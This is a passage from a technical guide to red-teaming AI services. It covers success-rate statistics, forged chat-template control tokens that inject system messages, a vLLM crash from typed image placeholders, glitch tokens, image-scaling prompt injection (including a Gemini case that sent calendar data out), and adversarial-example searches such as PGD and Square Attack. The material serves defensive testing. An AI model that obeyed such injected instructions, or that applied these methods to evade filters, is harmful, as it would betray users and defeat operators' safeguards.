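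The experiment used only one prompt and one model, so a tester cannot use its figures to predict how much another system will vary. But it shows that they cannot treat one run at temperature zero as the model's fixed response. If a forbidden answer appeared in eight runs out of 1,000, as "New York City" did, 50 independent runs would miss it about two times in three. The experiment also confirms that load alone can change an answer, so the tester in the kettle example still needed the engine's cache records.

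Making answers repeatable slows inference. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, vLLM with its default settings took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests. Thinking Machines Lab's first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 62 per cent longer than the default. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's developers built on this work and reduced the slowdown to about 34 per cent.

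Such a mode removes one source of variation, so a tester can use it to find the cause of a failure. The tester should still measure the success rate with the production settings.

### What a success rate shows

Suppose the tester makes 200 attempts to extract the assistant's system message and three succeed. The attack success rate is 1.5 per cent, but another 200 attempts could easily produce one success or six. A Clopper-Pearson interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For three successes in 200, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.3 to 4.3 per cent. The lower end is the rate at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would be equally rare.

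An attacker may need only one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* = 0.015 and *k* = 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 78 per cent. It is about 27 per cent at the lower end of the interval for *p* and about 99 per cent at the upper end. The test found a weakness but did not measure it precisely enough to show whether an attacker with 100 attempts would usually fail or almost always succeed.

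Now suppose that none of the 200 attempts had worked. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate is the value of *p* that solves

(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which is about 1.5 per cent. A completely clean result is therefore still compatible with a 78 per cent chance of success in 100 attempts. If the judge catches only 70 per cent of real successes, the bound rises to about 2.1 per cent. To bring it down to 0.1 per cent, even with a perfect judge, the tester would need about 3,000 clean runs. A report of "no successful attacks" means little without the number of attempts.

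These calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is often untrue. Suppose the 200 attempts consist of 20 prompts with ten replies each, and all three successes come from one prompt. That prompt may work about 30 per cent of the time and the other 19 never. An attacker who picked one prompt at random and sent it 100 times would have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who sent each of the 20 prompts five times would have a chance of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent.

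Similar replies also make a sample less informative than its size suggests. Statisticians often estimate the equivalent number of independent runs as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of runs per prompt and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. With 200 runs, ten per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the equivalent number is only about 36. If all 200 were clean, the upper bound would be roughly 8 per cent instead of 1.5. On a perfectly repeatable server at temperature zero, running one prompt 200 times would amount to a single observation.

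There are other reasons attempts may not be independent. A real attacker learns from refusals and rewrites the prompt, which may make later attempts more likely to work. The operator may suspend the account after ten suspicious requests, which would stop the attack. Faults that depend on server load tend to cluster, so 200 runs on a quiet night may not show how often they occur on a busy afternoon.

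Reporting results per prompt avoids some of these problems. garak's *Reporting* describes a measure called hit@k, which estimates the chance that at least one of *k* attempts with a given prompt succeeds, and averages it across prompts. If a prompt produced *c* successes in *n* replies, the estimate is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With one success in ten replies, hit@1 is 10 per cent and hit@5 is 50 per cent. The scanner also gives confidence intervals for success rates when it has at least 30 samples. It can allow for errors by its detectors, but where nobody has measured a detector's accuracy, it assumes that the detector is perfect.

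Two success rates are comparable only if they count the same thing. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application* treats this as a separate question from whether each test measures its rate accurately. If an attack works on 5 per cent of independent tries, a tester who counts every try will report 5 per cent, while one who gives each prompt ten tries and counts it as successful if any of them works will report about 40 per cent. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, a blog post from a maker of testing tools, warns that choices about attempts, success and prompts can shift the reported rate by 50 percentage points or more. Testers should therefore report a success rate together with the attacker's budget, the prompt set, the oracle used to judge success and the configuration.

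### What the tools automate and miss

Some widely used open-source tools automate parts of this work. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), from IBM Research and the Linux Foundation, searches for altered inputs that fool classifiers and can also test for model extraction and membership inference. Foolbox, from academic researchers, concentrates on altered inputs. Both save testers from writing the search algorithms. However, testers often run them on a model loaded directly into a Python program, which bypasses the image decoder and the serving engine. Testers then still need to check that any input found this way works through the real interface.

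Garak and Microsoft's PyRIT generate adversarial prompts for language models, record the replies and score them. By default, garak collects ten replies to each prompt, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, and logs successful attacks separately. Some of its tests directly involve the tokenizer, using invisible characters, encoded text and "glitch" tokens that provoke odd behaviour. Most of the others check what the model will say.

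Garak is under active development in 2026. AppSec Santa, a guide to security tools, dates version 0.14.0 to February, and NVIDIA has since released version 0.15.0. OWASP AI Exchange rated ART, Foolbox and PyRIT as active too, but its assessment dates from September 2024. Before using one of these three, a tester should check the date of its latest release and whether it works with current machine-learning libraries. Testers should also record the tool's version in the evidence, since a change to a detector can change the success rate of the same attack.

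Prompt collections can also fall behind attackers. NVISO describes a team that tested a chatbot against known attacks before launch. Two days after launch, a user extracted the system message with a variation the automated tests did not include. Some of Garak's tests adapt to the model's replies, but a person who understands the shop's business may still think of requests that no general tool would try.

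The larger gap is in testing the serving software. OWASP AI Exchange's coverage tables leave denial of service blank for all four tools. The tools also mainly check the reply to their own request, so they would miss any corruption that request caused in another customer's answer. To test the shop's server, the tester needs a script that simulates many customers, a monitor for memory and restarts, and a way to compare each answer with a clean replay. If the tester runs out of time, the final report should list the missing tests, because OWASP AI Exchange treats gaps in coverage as findings.

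## Inputs the model reads differently from the way they were checked

A shop's filter may approve a customer's message as text, and an employee may approve a photograph on a screen, but the model receives token numbers and a resized grid of pixels. An attacker can build an input that is harmless before the engine converts it and harmful afterwards. The tester therefore records the input before and after each conversion and compares the two. Comparing them is often easier than judging a model's answers, because a tokenizer or an image resizer with fixed settings should give the same result every time.

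### Text that becomes a control token

Imagine a chat template with three control tokens. Token 1 opens the system message, token 2 opens the user's message and token 3 opens the assistant's. Each also has a spelling in the tokenizer's files, and the spelling of token 1 is OPENSYSTEM. A conversation with one system message and one question should reach the model as

1, system message, 2, question, 3.

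Now a customer asks the shop's assistant to summarise a product review, and the review contains the word OPENSYSTEM. Tokenizers commonly look for reserved spellings before they cut up the rest of the text, so the model receives

1, system message, 2, question and start of review, 1, rest of review, 3.

Whoever wrote the review has opened a second system message, because the tokenizer turned the word OPENSYSTEM into a control token. If it had treated the word as ordinary text, it might have split it into OPEN, SYS and TEM. Both versions decode to the same ten letters, so you can't tell from a text-only log which one the model received.

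A chat template needs a way to produce control tokens, but standard software encodes messages with the same function, as Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) explain in *Nameless Tokenization*. They tested 256 of the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub, keeping those that had a chat template, had at least one control token and loaded without running the repository's own code. They rendered sample conversations to find which control tokens each template used, then put each token's spelling in a user message, by itself, in a sentence and in several other forms. All 256 tokenizers output the token's reserved number.

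The usual remedy is a setting that makes the tokenizer treat special tokens in messages as ordinary text. With the setting on, 56.6 per cent of the tokenizers still produced a control token, because the setting covers only tokens the model's developer has declared special. Developers often do not do this for the markers around tool calls, tool results and written reasoning. The 16 tokenizers from Meta, Google and OpenAI all passed with the setting on, but 84.7 per cent of the 59 from Qwen failed. A tester should therefore try every control token the template uses, even if the operator has turned the setting on.

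Forged template markers can make prompt injection much more effective. In *ChatInject* (2025), Chang, Jun and Lee wrapped injected instructions in a model's own template format. This raised the attack's success rate from about 5 to 32 per cent on AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that use tools. The attack also transferred to closed models.

That result could be a response to the control tokens or to text that looked like a template. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*. They planted an instruction with forged markers in the result of a tool call and counted how often the model then called the attacker's tool. The text was identical in every comparison, and only the token IDs changed. Encoding the markers as ordinary tokens makes the prompt longer, so the comparison run had the same number of extra tokens elsewhere. On Llama-3.1-8B,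 one type of attack succeeded about 98 per cent of the time with genuine control tokens and about 40 per cent with ordinary ones. The difference was between 39 and 66 percentage points on three of the four model families.

On Qwen3-8B, the difference was 8 points for one type of attack and close to zero for the other. That model could recognise a forged turn by reasoning about its text. When Zhan and colleagues stopped it from writing out its reasoning, the 8-point difference grew to about 50 points. An earlier experiment on the same model found no effect, which they attribute to a measure already so close to 100 per cent that it could hardly show one.

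Yang and colleagues also tested attacks on five models, and on some of them genuine control tokens mattered more when the system message said to treat the user's message as data. When the system message only stated the task, a forged user turn succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time with genuine control tokens and 92.8 per cent with misspelled markers that produced no control token, so genuine tokens could add little. With the added instruction, a forged turn on Llama-3.1-8B still worked 98.3 per cent of the time with control tokens, but only 50 per cent without them. A plain injected instruction worked 4.1 per cent of the time under the same system message.

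The forged word in the review exposes both a software fault and a model weakness. Preventing typed text from being converted into control tokens fixes only the software fault. In tests by Yang and colleagues, removing the control tokens raised the success rate of one attack, forged system messages, from 46.9 to 68 per cent. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, an attacker who searched for substitute markers came within 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points of the success rate on an undefended system. A report should state whether typed text can produce each control token and, separately, how often the model obeys imitations.

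### A placeholder without an image

Typed control tokens can also break the engine. In vLLM, users can type the placeholder tokens for images and videos as ordinary text. In versions from 0.6.1 up to but not including 0.20.0, a message that contained this text but had no image or video attached could cause an unhandled error, according to OSV's public vulnerability record *CVE-2026-44222* (2026).

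GitHub's *GHSA-HPV8-X276-M59F* (2026), the security advisory for the same fault, traces it to the code that works out token positions. Some vision models use the position of each part of an image, so this code looks up the image's dimensions in a list. For an ordinary request with one photograph, it counts one image among the tokens and reads the first entry in the list, which gives the number of frames, the height and the width.

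When a user types the placeholder text without attaching an image, the tokenizer produces the same tokens. The code again counts one image and tries to read the first entry, but the list is empty, so Python raises an index error. The two people who reported the problem reproduced it with a single request on vLLM 0.10.0 running Qwen2.5-VL. The server returned an error, and in some deployments the worker process also exits, which reduces the service's capacity until someone restarts it.

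The code relied on placeholders always arriving with media and did not check the length of the list before reading it. The message contains nothing that a filter for abusive or dangerous content is meant to block. To detect the mismatch without crashing anything, a tester can tokenize the message separately and compare the number of placeholders with the number of attached images and videos.

### One word, several token sequences

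Most current language models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding. To build one, engineers start with single bytes and find the pair of adjacent tokens that occurs most often in a large collection of text. They add the joined pair to the vocabulary and repeat this many times. The finished tokenizer applies the same joins in the same order, so it always splits a given text the same way.

The vocabulary usually allows a word to be split into tokens in more than one way. The word "kettle" could be one token, or "ket" and "tle", or six single letters. There are five places to cut between six letters, so if the vocabulary contains every piece, the word has 2⁵ = 32 possible token sequences, all of which decode to "kettle".

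Models can often read text that has been split into tokens in an unusual way. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) split the text of 20 benchmarks at random into smaller tokens than usual and gave it to three models not trained on such sequences. On average, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4 per cent of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 87.7 per cent and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 73.1 per cent. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) found that this tolerance also depends on the language, so a tester should repeat the test in the languages that customers use.

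A filter may itself be a language model with its own tokenizer, which may split text differently from the main model's. A word that is a single common token in one may be three rare tokens in the other. Small edits can widen the difference. *TokSuite* (2025), which compares models with different tokenizers, reports that in languages that build long words from many parts, changing a single "t" to a "d" can move all the token boundaries in a word. Spelling errors in Turkish lowered accuracy by 4 per cent with one tokenizer and by 41 per cent with another. Attackers can exploit such differences by altering a text so that the filter misses its meaning but the main model still interprets it correctly.

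The two tokenizers usually also have different control tokens. In the invented template, OPENSYSTEM opens a system message for the shop's model, but a filter from another developer would probably split it into ordinary tokens and not flag it. To find these differences, the tester runs both tokenizers on the same messages and lists every piece of text that only one of them turns into a control token.

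Clients that can send token numbers directly, as vLLM allows, can choose any of the 32 sequences for "kettle", so a filter that looks for particular token numbers could miss the word. The tester can turn the received numbers back into text and tokenize it again. If the new numbers differ from the received ones, the client sent a sequence that the tokenizer would not have produced.

### Tokens the model hardly learned

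Some tokens are in a model's vocabulary but were rare or absent in its training data. This can happen because engineers usually build the tokenizer separately, from a smaller collection of text. If a username appears many times in that collection, it may become a token even if it hardly ever appears in the model's training data. Engineers call such tokens under-trained, or "glitch tokens" when they cause strange behaviour.

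A person checking the text may see nothing unusual in an input that the model misreads. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked a model about "fortawesome", which it received as a single glitch token. The model described a game about building forts. When they put a space after "fort", it correctly described a library of icons.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) shows how to find under-trained tokens from a model's weights. For each token, a model stores an input embedding, a list of numbers it uses to read the token, and an output embedding, which it uses to score the token as the next one. In some models the two are the same. Each training step lowers the scores of tokens that were not the correct next token. Tokens that never appear in the training data are adjusted only in this way, so their output embeddings end up pointing in a similar direction.

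To find that direction, Land and Bartolo averaged the output embeddings of tokens known to be unused. If *u* is this average and *e* is the output embedding of another token, the cosine distance between them is

1 − (*e* · *u*) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*u*‖).

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles, so tokens with a small distance are suspect. For models with separate input embeddings, the length of a token's input embedding, ‖*e*‖, is an even simpler sign. It is unusually small for absent tokens because their embeddings either keep their small starting values or shrink towards zero during training.

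The researchers then tested the most suspicious 2 per cent of each vocabulary by prompting the model to repeat each token. They counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1 per cent. This usually confirmed between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the whole vocabulary. For Llama 3 8B, it confirmed 556 tokens. To see what the 2 per cent limit missed, they tested nearly the whole vocabulary of OLMo, a model with public training data. They confirmed 191 tokens, of which the shorter search had found 175.

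The results also support the explanation that the tokenizer and model were trained on different data. GPT-J, which reused the tokenizer from the older GPT-2, had 200 confirmed tokens, while GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer was built from its own training data, had ten. *MUTANT* (2025) later applied a similar method to two tokenizers built from the same text. The one that used the last tenth of its vocabulary for multi-word tokens had far fewer suspect tokens.

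A closed model's weights are not available, but a related open model may help. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, the open model's tokenizer extends the one used for GPT-4o. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) used the open weights to draw conclusions about GPT-5's training. One reader objected that many things affect the length of an embedding, including training choices that OpenAI may not have published. A tester can use the open weights to list suspect tokens, but still has to prompt the closed model to confirm them.

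*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes two other detectors, one that looks for unusual clusters of embeddings and one that searches for tokens that make the model's predictions especially uncertain. Tang and colleagues tested behaviour directly by asking ten models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. Each model failed at least one task on 12 to 20 per cent of its tokens. This is far more than Land and Bartolo found because the definition is much broader, and a model may use a word correctly without being able to count its letters.

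Even so, many of these failures matter in practice. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 of the failing tokens from each of five models and tested them on more realistic tasks, such as copying a string exactly or completing a name in code. The models failed at least one task for 70.7 per cent of the tokens. The tokens can also weaken a model's safeguards. Models gave unsafe answers 23.4 per cent of the time when glitch tokens were inserted into harmful requests, compared with 6.1 per cent when the same text was split into better-learned tokens. A tester with little time should start with suspect tokens that could plausibly appear in the client's product names, database fields or code.

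### Images that change when they shrink

To shrink an image, software calculates each new pixel from one or more old ones. The simplest method, nearest neighbour, keeps one old pixel and ignores those around it. Take a grid of 16 pixels, where 0 is black and 240 is nearly white:

```
  0  240  240  240
240  240  240  240
240  240    0  240
240  240  240  240
```

Suppose the software halves the width and height by keeping the top-left pixel of each block of four. This produces the result below on the left. Averaging each block instead produces the one on the right.

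```
  0  240          180  240
240    0          240  180
```

Two of the original's 16 pixels are black. Half of the left-hand result is black, but the same places in the right-hand result are only light grey. The effect grows as the image is shrunk further. If the left-hand method reduces an image to an eighth of its width and height, it keeps one pixel in 64, so a person who controls those pixels controls everything the model receives. Those pixels may look like faint specks to someone viewing the full-size picture.

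Other methods combine more pixels but weight them unequally. Bicubic resizing uses 16 old pixels for each new one. When the new pixel falls midway between old ones, one common version gives each of the four central pixels a weight of about 0.32 and each corner pixel about 0.004, so changes to the central pixels have far more effect.

Researchers first used image scaling attacks against image classifiers that required a fixed input size, and Quiring and colleagues analysed these attacks and defences against them in 2020. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (Trail of Bits, August 2025) applied the idea to prompt injection, using images whose written instructions became visible only after shrinking. The attack worked on the command-line tool, web interface and API of Google's Gemini, and on Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Genspark.

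On the command-line tool, the hidden text made the model send a user's calendar data to an outside email address. The attack also relied on a weakness in the application's settings, which let the tool use connected services without asking the user. The command-line tool showed no preview of the image. Vertex AI Studio showed one at full size, so the user still saw a different image from the one the model received.

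An attack made for one resizing method may fail on another, and software libraries implement the same method differently. Trail of Bits first sent test images with checkerboards, circles and slanted edges, and used the distortions to identify each system's resizer. The firm showed that the attacks were possible but did not publish success rates.

Later papers do give success rates, but they measure different things. *Chameleon* (2025) reports 84.5 per cent for attacks that adapted to the model's responses and 32.1 per cent for fixed ones. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used a stricter definition in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, counting an attack as successful only if the model missed the hidden text at 512 × 512 pixels and reported it from a smaller copy. They tested 300 images on four closed models and found that success depended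 heavily on the size of the copy.

| Size of the smaller copy | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

A tester needs to know the size at which the model receives images, because a result at 64 × 64 would greatly overstate the risk from these images on a system that shrinks them only to 336 × 336. A model can also read the hidden text without following it. When Zhao, Ji and colleagues placed the images on web pages, an agent based on Gemini-3-Flash noticed the instructions in 67.67 per cent of cases but took a relevant harmful action in only 4 per cent, compared with 2.33 per cent for the baseline images.

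They also built a detector that compares the full-size image with nine smaller copies, made at three sizes with three resizing methods. It rejects the image if text appears consistently in the small copies but not in the original. In a separate test, the detector reduced the attack success rate from 61.4 to 24.3 per cent, and from 42.5 to 15 per cent for attacks trained to avoid it. It rejected none of 70 harmless images, but the true false-alarm rate could still be about 4 per cent. Blurring or compressing the images made almost no difference.

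The same kind of gap can occur with audio, because services often convert recordings before the model receives them. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), a Black Hat Europe talk about the Trail of Bits research, lists audio conversion among other possible routes for prompt injection.

### Comparing the input at each step

The tester logs four versions of each input on an isolated copy of the service and compares them. Invented customer messages are best because the logs contain everything the user sent.

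| Version to log | What to compare it with | Mismatch to flag |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input, including files and any token numbers | What the filter or person approved | Content that nobody checked |
| Rendered template | The list of messages and their roles | A missing, extra or misplaced marker |
| Token identifiers | The control tokens that the template should produce, and the number of attached files | An unexpected control token, or a placeholder without an image |
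| Resized image | The original image | Text or an object that appears in only one of them |

The tester finds out which control tokens to expect by rendering the same conversation with a harmless word in place of each message. In the invented template, this gives control tokens 1, 2, 3. The conversation with the forged review gives 1, 2, 1, 3, and a simple script can flag the extra 1. The log has to contain the token numbers, since the text would look the same whether it was encoded as a control token or as ordinary text.

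For images, the tester should save the exact pixels that the engine passes to the model. Shrinking the original again with another program may hide the problem, because that program may combine the pixels differently. A text-recognition program can read both the original and the saved image and flag words that appear in only one, and a person can check a sample for other differences. A classifier needs the same check, comparing objects and labels instead of words.

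A mismatch is a software finding even if it doesn't affect the model's output. To measure its effect, the tester sends the input repeatedly and reports a success rate, as with any other attack on the model.

A customer of a hosted model usually cannot see the last three versions, but may be able to infer something about them. If the provider reports each prompt's token count, a typed marker that adds one token has probably become a control token, while one that adds several has probably remained ordinary text. Zhan and colleagues give a Qwen3 example in which the same 12 characters make either one control token or six ordinary ones. The customer can also send test patterns like those from Trail of Bits and ask the model to describe them, which may show whether the service shrinks images and roughly how.

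## Searching for inputs that make the model give the wrong output

A photograph can reach the model just as the user sent it and still get the wrong label. Suppose a shop refunds kettles that arrive damaged, and customers upload photographs that an image classifier labels "damaged" or "intact". A dishonest customer with an intact kettle wants a picture that looks like the same kettle but gets the label "damaged". To find out how easily that customer could succeed, the tester writes a program that changes a picture slightly, checks how the change affects the classifier's output, and uses the result to choose the next change.

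Call the picture *x*, its correct label *y* and the classifier *f*. The program looks for a change *d* that does the following:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *d*), *y*), with *d* in *S*.

Here *L* is the loss, which rises as the classifier gives the correct label less probability. A common choice is −log *p*ᵧ, where *p*ᵧ is the probability of the correct label. *S* is the set of changes the tester allows. If the attacker wants a particular label, the program can maximise the probability of that label instead. The two searches are the same when there are only two labels, but with 1,000 labels, getting a chosen label is usually much harder than getting any wrong one.

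### Choosing which changes to allow

Most research on images sets a limit, ε, on how much any pixel's value may change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 8/255 allows each to change by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Researchers call this an ℓ∞ limit. An ℓ₂ limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a few pixels can change a lot if the others hardly change. Under a small limit of either type, people still see the same object, so the original label is still correct.

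A real attacker may have more or less freedom than this. A customer who uploads a file controls every pixel in it. If the shop's app accepts only live photos from the phone's camera, the customer has to alter the kettle or the scene around it. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition systems, and black and white stickers that misled a road-sign classifier. Physical changes like these have to work at different distances and angles and in different light, so a tester imitating them should average the loss over many simulated views of the object.

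Other kinds of input have their own constraints. A malicious program must still run after the attacker has altered it, and a record of network traffic cannot contain more failed connections than total connections. Vassilev and colleagues cite two papers on security classifiers, both of which found that attacks designed for images produce impossible inputs when applied unchanged. Fooling a classifier with such an input gives the client no evidence of what a real attacker could do.

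The set of allowed changes can also be too narrow. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing web page detector that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring rather than an optimisation program. A search that only changes pixel values by up to 8/255 would not include cropping. For the shop's classifier, the tester should try cropped, blurred and badly lit kettles as well as small pixel changes.

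### Following the gradient

A white-box tester can calculate the gradient of the loss, which has one number for each pixel showing how a small increase in that pixel's value would change the loss. Changing thousands of pixels in the right directions can have a large effect even if each change is tiny.

Take a classifier that multiplies each of 10,000 features by a weight and adds up the results. It labels the kettle "damaged" if the total is above zero. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each feature by 0.01. The attacker raises the features with positive weights and lowers the others, so each change adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score. Together they add

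10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.

A picture that scored −0.5 now scores 0.5 and gets the other label. If the attacker had chosen the directions at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by only about 0.01.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this argument to explain why classifiers are so easy to fool. The effect on the score grows with the number of features, even though the largest change to any one feature stays the same. The researchers trained a simple model of this type to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6 per cent of ordinary images and 99 per cent of images in which each feature was changed by at most 0.25.

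Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same approach to work. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

*d* = ε · sign(∇ₓ *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)).

Here ∇ₓ *L* is the gradient, and sign replaces each number in it with 1 or −1. Every pixel therefore moves by the full limit in the direction that should raise the loss. With a limit of 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store, this changed the label that the network GoogLeNet gave a photograph.

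One large step can overshoot because the gradient changes along the way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took many small steps and recalculated the gradient after each. This method is called projected gradient descent, or PGD:

*d*ₖ₊₁ = Π(*d*ₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ *L*(*f*(*x* + *d*ₖ), *y*))).

Here α is the step size, and Π replaces the change with the nearest one the limit allows. If the limit is 0.03 and the step size is 0.01, a pixel that starts at 0.50 and keeps moving up will reach 0.53 after three steps. It then stays there unless its gradient changes sign.

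Testers usually run PGD from several random starting points, since each may lead to a different result. Mądry and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits that they had trained to resist attacks, with a limit of 0.3. Its accuracy was 95.6 per cent against the single-step method, 93.2 per cent against 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3 per cent against 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. The single-step method found fewer than half as many errors as the longest search.

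The program works with exact decimal numbers, which an image file does not store. Rounding, compression and resizing may each undo the attack, so the tester should save the altered picture in a format the shop accepts and upload it through the real interface before counting a success.

### A standard test for classifiers

PGD requires the tester to choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and poor choices can make a weak classifier appear robust. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, which is designed to remove those choices. It runs four searches on each image and counts the image as safe only if all four fail.

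AutoAttack runs four searches. Two are versions of PGD that use different losses and adjust their own step size. They start with large steps and check their progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, they halve the step size and continue from the best change so far. The third search, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two labels. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. Together, the searches can take up to 1,900 gradient-based steps and make up to 5,000 further queries for each image.

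Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers that claimed to have made models more robust. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 per cent. The researchers had not necessarily been careless, since some had tried to follow published guidelines for testing defences.

The choice of attack can change which model appears more robust. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for defended ImageNet classifiers on the same 1,000 images, with perturbations limited to 4/255. One classifier had an accuracy of 48.4 per cent under 100 steps of PGD and 42.4 per cent under AutoAttack, while another had 46.0 and 43.1 per cent. The 0.7-point difference under AutoAttack is too small, on 1,000 images, to establish which is more robust.

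Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. It tests only the model, so for the shop, the tester would run it on a private copy of the kettle classifier, then try the pictures that fooled the copy on the service.

### Searching without the weights

The dishonest customer probably cannot get the classifier's weights, but could instead run a white-box search on a substitute model and send the resulting pictures to the real one, as in the earlier example of the horse photographs. This works because models trained for the same task often make similar mistakes. The search requires no queries to the target, and testing each finished picture takes only one. However, if the customer trains the substitute on the target's outputs, collecting those outputs also takes queries.

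The result of a transfer attack depends heavily on the substitute model. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. It labelled 87.3 per cent of unaltered images correctly, but seven steps of PGD using its own gradients reduced this to 50.0 per cent. When they ran the same search on a separately trained copy and transferred the images, accuracy was 64.2 per cent. When the substitute had only ordinary training, accuracy was 86.0 per cent. A failed transfer may therefore mean only that the tester chose a poor substitute.

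An attacker can also learn from the target's answers. If the service returns a score for each label, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, show that a simple random search can work well. The program tracks the margin

*f*ᵧ(*x* + *d*) − max *f*ₖ(*x* + *d*), over all labels *k* other than *y*,

which is the correct label's lead over its nearest rival. When the margin falls below zero, the classifier gives a wrong label.

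The program first adds vertical stripes, one pixel wide, that change the picture as much as the limit allows. It then picks a random square, changes the colour inside it and sends the new picture to the service. It keeps the square if the margin has fallen, and otherwise discards it and tries another. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the first squares have sides of about 50 pixels, and later ones are smaller.

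Squares work well because many image classifiers process a picture through small square windows, and a solid square fills many of them. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed scattered pixels instead, the average number of queries on one network rose from 73 to 339.

They tested three normally trained ImageNet classifiers, allowing 10,000 queries per image and a limit of 0.05, or about 13 of 255 steps. The search failed on at most 0.3 per cent of the images. Successful searches took an average of 197 queries on Inception v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16. The median on VGG-16 was a single query, because the stripes alone were usually enough.

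Many services return only a label. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) searches for the boundary where that label changes. It mixes random noise into the kettle photograph until the classifier mislabels it. It then tries a picture halfway between the original and the noisy version, and keeps halving the interval until it has a mislabelled picture very close to the boundary.

At that point, the program sends about 100 copies of the picture, each with a different tiny random change *u*. If a copy gets the wrong label, it counts as 1, and if it gets the correct one, it counts as −1. The average

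(1/*B*) Σ φ(*x*′ + δ*u*ᵦ) *u*ᵦ

estimates the direction that leads away from the correct label. Here *x*′ is the picture near the boundary, *B* is the number of copies, φ is the 1 or −1, and δ sets the size of the random changes. The program takes a step in this direction, returns to the boundary at a point closer to the original picture, and repeats the process with more copies.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet images with a 50-layer ResNet. The table gives the median size of the largest change to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

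| Queries per image | Any wrong label | A chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.057 | 0.329 |
| 5,000 | 0.017 | 0.219 |
| 20,000 | 0.007 | 0.091 |

After 1,000 queries, the typical change was still slightly larger than Square Attack's limit of 0.05. Square Attack needed an average of 73 queries on a similar network, so hiding the scores can make an attack take more than ten times as many queries. It does not prevent the attack, since 20,000 labels were enough to find changes smaller than 2/255.

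Published estimates of query numbers vary partly because they combine these situations. OWASP's *Input threats*, a page of the AI Exchange guide, gives thousands of queries as typical for an attacker who knows nothing about the model, while Vassilev and colleagues say that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. A tester should base the query budget on the client's own interface, including what it returns and how quickly it accepts requests. Chen and colleagues noted that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time, so 20,000 queries would have taken about 11 minutes. OWASP calculates that 10,000 queries at one a minute would take about a week. An attacker with several accounts could work faster, but the service might detect thousands of nearly identical images.

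Small random variations in the service can cause both programs to make wrong choices. If the score changes slightly with server load, Square Attack may keep a useless square or discard a useful one. The tester can measure this variation by sending the unaltered picture 20 times, then repeat any query that changes the score by no more than that amount.

### Searching for text

For a language model, the attacker looks for a piece of text *s* that makes a chosen reply more likely. Suppose the customer with the opened kettle wants the shop's assistant to confirm a 30-day return period. If *q* is the rest of the prompt and the desired reply consists of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the search maximises

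log *p*(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ | *q*, *s*) = Σᵢ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | *q*, *s*, *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁).

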